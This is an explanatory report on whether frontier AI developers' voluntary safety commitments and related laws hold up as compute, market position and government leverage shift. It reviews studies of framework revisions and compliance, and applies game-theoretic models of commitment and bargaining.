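# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments and governance rules survive shifts in compute, market and state power

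## What the commitments and rules are, and what it means for them to survive

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse, and in some cases to hold a model back altogether. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law required the companies to make them. Governments have since begun to write parts of them into law. A governance rule is a requirement that a law, a regulator or a government order imposes on developers.

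The commitments and rules were made when particular companies led the field, particular companies had the chips, and governments wanted particular things from them. These conditions keep changing. It matters whether the promises survive such changes because a promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until a company has such a model and a rival close behind.

The technical reason for safety commitments is that developers do not know what a new model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. Anthropic, writing for the British AI safety summit of November 2023, compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary commitments let companies try different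 ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across several legal systems. They add that a pledge can look like significant action when the company has changed nothing.

### The promises, from 2023 on

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. The fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is short and general. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters) and help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. They would also develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, report publicly on their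 systems' capabilities and limits, research social risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same matters came into force, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted on the day the first commitments were announced that nobody had settled who would check compliance. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that the government had still not created any mechanism for monitoring it.

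Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP, took effect on 19 September 2023 and differed in being conditional. Anthropic defined AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as 50% overall success on a list of test tasks. Each level required stricter security and stricter conditions for release. Anthropic undertook to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it was adopting these commitments unilaterally, without requiring rivals to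 sign anything first. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP up to 3.4. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic retreated from the pause commitment.

The conditional form then spread to a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the large American developers, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The signatories would name thresholds at which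 a severe risk becomes intolerable, check whether a model had crossed them, and explain how they would keep risk below them. Their strongest promise, in the copy that AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is not to develop or deploy a model at all if, "in the extreme", no mitigation can keep it below the thresholds.

Four more companies signed in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and helped to originate the idea of such policies. METR's list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows nothing published by six signatories: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing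 practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still recorded no published framework from Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. It also recorded none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had never signed.

Two jurisdictions now refer to developers' safety frameworks in their rules. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. In both places the company writes the framework, so it can revise the promises that the law requires it to keep without any change to the law itself.

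### How a safety framework works

Frameworks use different terms, but each is a set of if-then statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve of them against the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the ideal form it describes, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. If the company cannot achieve that protection, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

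OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

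In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of a model called Astra showed a marked advance in coding and hacking. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical. This classification required stronger safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

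Crossing the framework's highest threshold changed the terms of Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged the safeguards sufficient. Commercial or political pressure could influence any of those steps without any change to the framework's text. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership give up its ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

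### Three kinds of power, and how to see them

Compute is the computing power a company uses to train and run models. Outsiders can measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) if the developer discloses the number or there is enough information to estimate it. They can also look at chip purchases, the electrical capacity of data centres, and whether a company owns its machines or rents them from a provider that could switch them off.

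Market position is how a company stands against its rivals. It can be measured by revenue, number of users, money raised or the rank of the company's best model on shared tests. These measures can give different results, since the company with the strongest model may have a weaker business than its rivals. Anyone who claims that a developer loosened a rule because it had "fallen behind" should therefore specify the measure.

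State leverage is a government's means of making a company comply: contracts, official designations, export licences, fines and prosecutions. It is easiest to see when a government uses it. For instance, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But a private threat that works leaves no order or cancelled contract, so the public record probably understates how much leverage governments have.

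A developer's compute and market position matter relative to its rivals'. A developer that doubles its compute while its rivals triple theirs is in a weaker position than before. Leverage is also relative, because it depends on each side's alternatives. For example, a contract gives a government little leverage over a company that has plenty of other customers.

### Text, compliance and effect

A rule survives a shift in power only if its text stays in place, the company still complies with it, and it still has the same effect on risk.

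The text is the easiest to check, though this is harder than it sounds. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the published frameworks and classed each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or newly added. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the person responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose, or the consequence of a result. Even obtaining the versions took work. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name.

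A company complies when it does what the text requires. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each signatory had published up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. A zero on an indicator means that they found no public evidence. A company may still have kept the promise without telling anyone, particularly if the promise concerns the security of its model weights, so public evidence can confirm compliance but can rarely prove a breach.

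Effect is how much a rule changes the danger compared with having no rule, and almost nobody can observe it directly. A company may run tests that it would have run anyway. Or it may restrict a dangerous ability in its own model while a rival releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with the same ability. In that case the rule's text is unchanged and the company fully complies with it, but most of the protection is gone.

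A rule's effect on total risk depends on what rivals do, but companies should not necessarily write their rivals' behaviour into their rules, because that may make the rules easier for everyone to loosen. In a footnote to the first RSP, Anthropic allowed that a model's safety level might fall if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available, but it excluded the effect of other companies' language models in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". Stelling and colleagues found that several developers now measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards sink collectively.

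### Five ways for a rule to fail

A commitment most plainly fails to survive when it is deleted, so that it appears in one version of a document but not the next. Companies also move commitments into companion documents, where the wording may or may not bind them equally, so those documents have to be checked before a deletion is counted. Governments delete rules too. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were never undone, as Wang and colleagues note. Those commitments are unmonitored, however, so their survival may mean little.

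Rewriting keeps a commitment in place but changes what it requires, by replacing "must" with "may" or dropping a named item from a list. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as setting the scope of a promise, so removing an item is a material change, but treats items after "for example" as only illustrations. This distinction matters when the missing item is a test that the company would have found awkward.

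Non-compliance means breaking a commitment or rule while its wording stays the same. The penalty for breaking a purely voluntary commitment is embarrassment, and only if someone notices. California's law adds fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A rule can also come to cover less while everyone obeys it, because the technology or a company's rank has changed. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model. If "current" means current at the time of release, the July wording exempts the next model from a signatory that has fallen behind, because a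 competitor already has a stronger one. The September wording covers that model, but it exempts a smaller model with dangerous abilities if the company already has a better one. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced, so a model can also fall outside that definition when the frontier advances, however dangerous the model remains.

Finally, a government can override a company's rule by demanding a use that the rule forbids or forbidding a release that it allows. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The government was stricter than the company, so the override may well have lowered the risk, but the company's framework no longer determined whether the model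 stayed available.

### When a revision is a correction

Some rules were loosened for good reason. The first frameworks set requirements for systems that did not yet exist. In the first RSP, Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and provided for course corrections from the start. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. If a set of test tasks turns out to be a poor guide to whether a model can replicate itself, keeping the 50% pass mark on those tasks preserves the rule's wording at the expense of its effect.

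A company can also loosen its safeguards without changing its rule. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model the company released under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, without having established that the model required it, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Removing them for that reason would have complied with the policy as written.

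Outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer that changes a commitment is correcting it or retreating from it. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because California makes developers justify material changes to their frameworks, but neither California nor the EU requires a list of every commitment that changed. A reader can therefore see the justification without learning everything it covers. Zhu's categories do not settle the question either, since they count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and a weaker commitment may still be a better one.

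A developer that relaxes a rule soon after losing its lead may be yielding to pressure, or it may be fixing a rule that it would have fixed anyway. The timing and the revised document can be the same in both cases, so it helps more to ask whether the company cites new evidence about the danger or cites its competitors, and whether another safeguard now covers the same risk.

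## How much published commitments have been weakened or left unmet

When frontier developers change a commitment in their safety frameworks, they loosen it about three times as often as they tighten it, according to Zhu, who traced individual commitments from one published version to the next. Other researchers have assessed companies at a single point in time, by looking for evidence that they kept the White House commitments, scoring how much their frameworks promise, or asking a panel of experts to grade their conduct.

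### What developers change in their frameworks

Zhu compared successive versions of developers' published frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Twelve developers have published a framework, but only seven had at least two labelled versions that Zhu could compare. Those seven had nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu's main analysis covers twelve of those pairs. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". Zhu traced 710 commitment instances, including 173 that were new in the later version and so are not among the 306 changes.

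The 75% is a share of the changes, not of the commitments. Zhu's counts imply that revisions weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of existing commitments, strengthened 14%, and kept the substance of the other 43%. The counts also give every commitment the same weight. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, which counts as one weakening. So does Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for a model at its high-risk threshold.

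Anthropic began to loosen the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy well before version 3.0. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Anthropic could meet with temporary measures. A narrower promise to pause training lasted until version 3.0, when Anthropic dropped it as unrealistic for one company acting alone.

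Several developers have also removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous capability level as AI that substantially speeds up AI development, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version of that definition refers only to "historical rates". xAI had required models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release, but replaced this with a general statement about acceptable risk. Without a number, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes a broken commitment harder to detect.

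In nine of the twelve pairs, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 (6 of 16 changes were weakenings), Meta's 2026 revision (11 of 24) and a small xAI revision in late 2025 (1 of 4). Meta also added 57 commitments, a third of all additions in the data. The overall result does not depend on any single company, since the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% whichever one is left out.

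Two revisions from the first months of 2026 show how far developers can differ.

| Zhu's counts | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in the earlier version | 69 | 39 |
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 56 | 6 |
| Strengthened | 4 | 10 |
| Added | 26 | 11 |
| Changes the company announced | 28 | 14 |
| Changes it announced in part | 31 | 10 |
| Changes it did not announce | 27 | 3 |

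The two companies published these revisions less than two months apart, so industry-wide conditions cannot explain the difference. But Google DeepMind had already loosened its commitments in its previous revision, in September 2025, when 17 of its 23 changes to existing commitments weakened them. Comparing only one revision of each framework would therefore overstate how much the two companies differ.

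None of this shows that the companies behave differently. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### How much of the change they announce

Zhu also asked whether the companies tell readers what they have changed. The test imagines someone who reads only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. If that reader would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, the change is partially announced. If the account does not identify it at all, the change is silent. The silent revision rate is then the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, in a strict and a lenient form:

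$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of material changes, including additions, $P$ is the number that were partially announced and $S$ is the number that were silent. Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent, so the strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. xAI has no rate because it published no account for any of its four revisions. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, and including them would have lowered the rates.

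In its first safety framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second version has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change. Although Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, mostly on why it was loosening its commitments, it did not identify 27 of the changes. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

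On the strict reading, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mention their weakenings about as often as their strengthenings, but describe them less clearly. In the Google DeepMind revision in the table, the company stated the direction of eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new things they have built.

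These rates depend on the unit being counted. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is no comparable figure for standards in other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

The main weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model coded them first, and Zhu, who had written the codebook and held the hypothesis, reviewed the disputed cases. Other Claude models then repeated the coding as a check. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework accounts for more of the weakenings than any other company's, though the share of weakenings is still 67% without it. Two of the checking models' codes closely matched the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and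 0 is chance. They scored about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that methodologists require for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate is especially fragile. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the rows on which the models had disagreed. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The finding that developers mostly loosen their commitments is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how much they leave unsaid.

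### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a legal "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. At present, a general remark can suffice, such as that safeguard requirements have become less prescriptive. Developers gave only this kind of notice for a third of the changes in the data.

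A redline is the easiest way to meet the duty. Zhu tested one on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted two or left them unclear. But a redline also marks trivial edits such as punctuation fixes, and this one did not show the direction of two of the five changes. If the duty is to include direction, as Zhu wants, developers would have to add notes to the redline. Zhu also expects that some developers might comply in form only, by publishing redlines without flagging the important edits.

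The duty would give auditors a record of what a developer used to promise, though it would not stop the developer from weakening those promises. Without that record, an auditor who checks a company against its current framework treats every unannounced weakening as the baseline.

### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

A company can also fail to act on a promise without changing its wording. In the most detailed study of this, Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against the 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the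 cut-off at the end of 2024.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done without promising anything. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something.

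Scores also varied widely by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities by outsiders | 34% |
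| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking by default. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

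Security of model weights has two averages because the study gives Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, a score of zero in one place and 100% in the score tables. With either score, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero, and no frontier developer scored above 67%. The low average is weak evidence of a breach, because the commitment fitted some signatories badly, since they hardly develop models of their own, and others may have good security practices that they don't disclose.

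Wang and colleagues, unlike Zhu, had two people score every item independently. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can keep a promise this loose through almost any change in its circumstances.

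The study covers a single period, so it cannot show whether compliance rose or fell. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about a commitment, for example six months after making it, so that outsiders can see whether they changed anything.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored AI companies' safety frameworks themselves against 65 weighted criteria from established risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge of this work. The median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, and Cohere scored lowest (8%). The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their risk management practices.

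It is more realistic to judge the frameworks against the best provisions companies have already adopted. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. This may mean that the leaders could easily promise more. Stelling and colleagues also suggest, less encouragingly, that companies far from the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises. If so, those promises have survived only because they haven't been tested.

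Vague wording lowered many scores, since "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. In other high-risk industries, such arrangements help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and Stelling and colleagues expect the lack of them to matter more as competition intensifies.

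The study also describes one of the clearest cases of an unmet promise. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber abilities. In August, xAI published a final version without the capability thresholds. The final version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "may notify". xAI gave no reasons for the changes, so the order of events does not establish why it made them.

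These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company can score well for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of the RSP, not version 3.0. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

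The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute publishes it twice a year and says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. For this edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the institute's summary, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

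The leading companies do not come out in the same order everywhere, because each study measures something different:

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Index, July 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
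| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 1.23 | 0.65 |

The index scores run from 0 to 4.3. Between July 2025 and July 2026, every company in the table except xAI improved. Between December 2025 and July 2026, however, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek dropped a grade or more, and only Meta rose. The institute has changed its indicators over time and the experts choose their own weights, so small differences between editions mean little.

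The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels, yet none of the four scored lower than a year earlier. Anthropic kept the top grade even as the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the retreat in version 3.0. A company's overall grade can therefore stay level after it gives up its most demanding promise, because research, transparency and better testing offset the loss. The finding about pauses is more useful than the grades for judging whether commitments survive.

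Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which hold four of the five lowest scores, did not answer the survey, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of disclosure. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the frameworks. The passages that Zhu quotes confirm that Anthropic's and Meta's wording became looser.

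### What a test of cause would need

These studies show that developers have loosened many commitments during three years in which the balance of power in the industry kept shifting. None of the studies measures compute, market position or state leverage, or links any loosening to a particular shift.

To link revisions to shifts in power, researchers would have to choose a measure of power before looking at the revisions. Zhu's collection of framework versions already supplies the dates and directions of the changes, but a publication date is a poor guide to when a company decided on a change. A developer that expects to lose its lead may rewrite its framework while still ahead.

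Researchers would also need to compare these developers with others whose position stayed the same over the same months. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of an industry-wide change, such as a new law or better tests, for an effect of power. The small number of revisions makes such comparisons difficult. Zhu compared revisions before and after California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, and found strict silent revision rates of 60% and 67%. Three revisions fell before that date and five after it, from partly different companies, and Zhu drew no causal conclusion. Eight revisions can be split into three and five in only 56 ways, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance about once in 56 tries. Developers that never published a framework are missing from the data, although they may have given way to pressure soonest.

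Comparing how different commitments change within one revision would help show whether competitive pressure weakened them. That pressure should most affect promises that slow a developer down or reduce its sales, such as a promise to delay a release, and should hardly affect an anonymous channel for staff complaints. If a developer that has fallen behind its competitors loosens its promise to delay releases but leaves the complaints channel unchanged, pressure becomes a more likely explanation than a general tidying of the document. The developer may also have changed the promise because of what it learned by trying to keep it, since that is how companies learn most about their more demanding promises.

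The clearest evidence on whether shifts in power weaken commitments would come from a shift unrelated to anything developers had learned about risk. A chip shortage or cancelled data-centre contract that affected only one developer would be a better test than a rival's release of a stronger model, which increases competition but also gives everyone new information about what such models can do. Researchers would have to compare the tests the company ran, the safeguards it applied and the releases it delayed before and after the shift. Only the developers hold those records, so such a study would depend on their cooperation or on auditors with the right to inspect them.

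## Why a rule can depend on the balance of power behind it

Researchers who want to show that a shift in power weakened a safety commitment need to explain how it could have done so. Political scientists have developed several explanations, mostly for why states break agreements that no court can enforce. In these explanations, a party keeps a rule only while breaking it would bring the party more harm than benefit, and a change in the party's strength can alter both. Other scholars think that norms, reputation, law and habit can keep a rule in force after the original balance of power has changed.

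### Promises between rivals who will meet again

Suppose two companies have each promised to spend three months testing every new model before releasing it. Each earns R per round if both keep the promise and P if neither does. If only one breaks it, that company reaches the market first and earns T, while the other earns S. This is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S (Axelrod, 2000). In a single round, each company does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. So both break it and earn P, although both would have preferred R.

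Repetition can change this. As Axelrod explains, players who don't know when the game will end can make their own behaviour depend on what the other did before, so even egoists have a reason to cooperate. He calls this influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future". Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. A company has a low d if it is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose also that both companies abandon the promise for good after any breach. A company that keeps the promise earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A company that breaks it earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

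$$d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The payoffs in this table are made up, but they show how the condition responds to a change in power.

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest d at which the company keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The prize for leading grows | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The company grows strong enough to do fairly well without the rule | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
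| The company does equally well without the rule | 5 | 3 | 3 | none below 1 |

In the last row, the company loses nothing when the rule ends, so the threat of ending it has no effect, however much the company cares about the future.

Each company has its own T, R, P and d, and the rule fails as soon as one company's values no longer meet the condition. A company that has grown strong may therefore leave a rule that its rivals still want. Losing strength may make a company need the rule more. If its P falls from 1 to 0, for instance, it will keep the promise at any d of 0.4 or above. But a weakened company has a low d if it might run out of money within a year, and a high T if it could regain its position with a single early release. Knowing that a company fell behind is therefore not enough to explain why it loosened a commitment.

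A government can influence whether companies keep their voluntary commitments by changing P. If companies expect a strict law to follow if those commitments collapse, P is low and they have good reason to keep them. If a new government drops the threat of legislation, P might rise from 1 to 2.5, and the lowest d that sustains the commitments from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the companies' strength relative to one another hasn't changed.

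Ending a rule permanently is also the harshest form of this punishment. With the starting payoffs, suspending the rule for one round never deters a breach, because the company gains 2 now and loses 2 later, and the later loss counts for less. Suspending it for two rounds deters a breach if d is at least 0.62. Companies have less reason to avoid a breach if everyone quickly forgives it.

### When a company expects to be overtaken

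These calculations assume that the payoffs stay the same from round to round. If the parties can see a shift in power coming, the rule may fail before the shift happens. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides could avoid those costs by settling in advance. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which two sides may be unable to agree on a settlement they both prefer to war because one of them would have a reason to break it later.

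In his example, state A is weaker now but growing. It would like to avoid a war while it is weak, so it offers B generous terms. But once A is stronger it can demand more, and B will have to accept. A's promise to stay generous is worthless because nobody can enforce it. B therefore compares fighting now with the peace it will get later. If A's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ to p₂, and war costs B an amount c, then B attacks whenever

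$$d\,p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-d)^2$$

Even a small shift in power can lead B to attack if B cares about the future. Suppose d = 0.95 and B's losses from a war would equal twice the value of everything at stake in one round. B then attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 54%, because B would suffer the losses from war only once but would have to live with the worse terms forever.

Fearon stresses that this problem can arise even when neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. B doesn't need to fear an attack, only the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. A can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, as a solution of this kind.

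Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of breakdown, including coups and civil wars. Two parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share of the whole stream, but force destroys part of it, and the share each can lock in changes over time. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the parties can lock in at time t, and B the value of the whole stream. Party 1 is about to become stronger. To keep the peace, it can offer party 2 everything in this round, plus whatever will be left in later rounds after party 1 has taken what its new strength secures. If that is less than M₂(t), party 2 prefers to fight. Powell rearranges this into a condition for breakdown:

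$$d\,M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power in one round is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. If war would destroy 10% of the benefits and the parties are very patient, peace fails once party 1's chance of winning is set to rise by more than about 11 percentage points in a round. If war would destroy 20%, the rise must exceed 25 points. Agreements can therefore withstand rapid shifts in power if everyone would lose a lot by breaking them.

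In the two-developer example, one company leads today, but its rival is building data centres that will put it ahead next year. The rival can promise to go on testing for three months after it takes the lead, but the leader cannot enforce that promise. Under this theory, the leader may therefore skip its own tests now, while that still brings an advantage. Here the company that expects to decline breaks the rule before it declines, whereas in the repeated game the rule could fail because a company had already become strong enough to do without it. A researcher who looked only at companies that loosened their commitments after falling behind would miss both cases.

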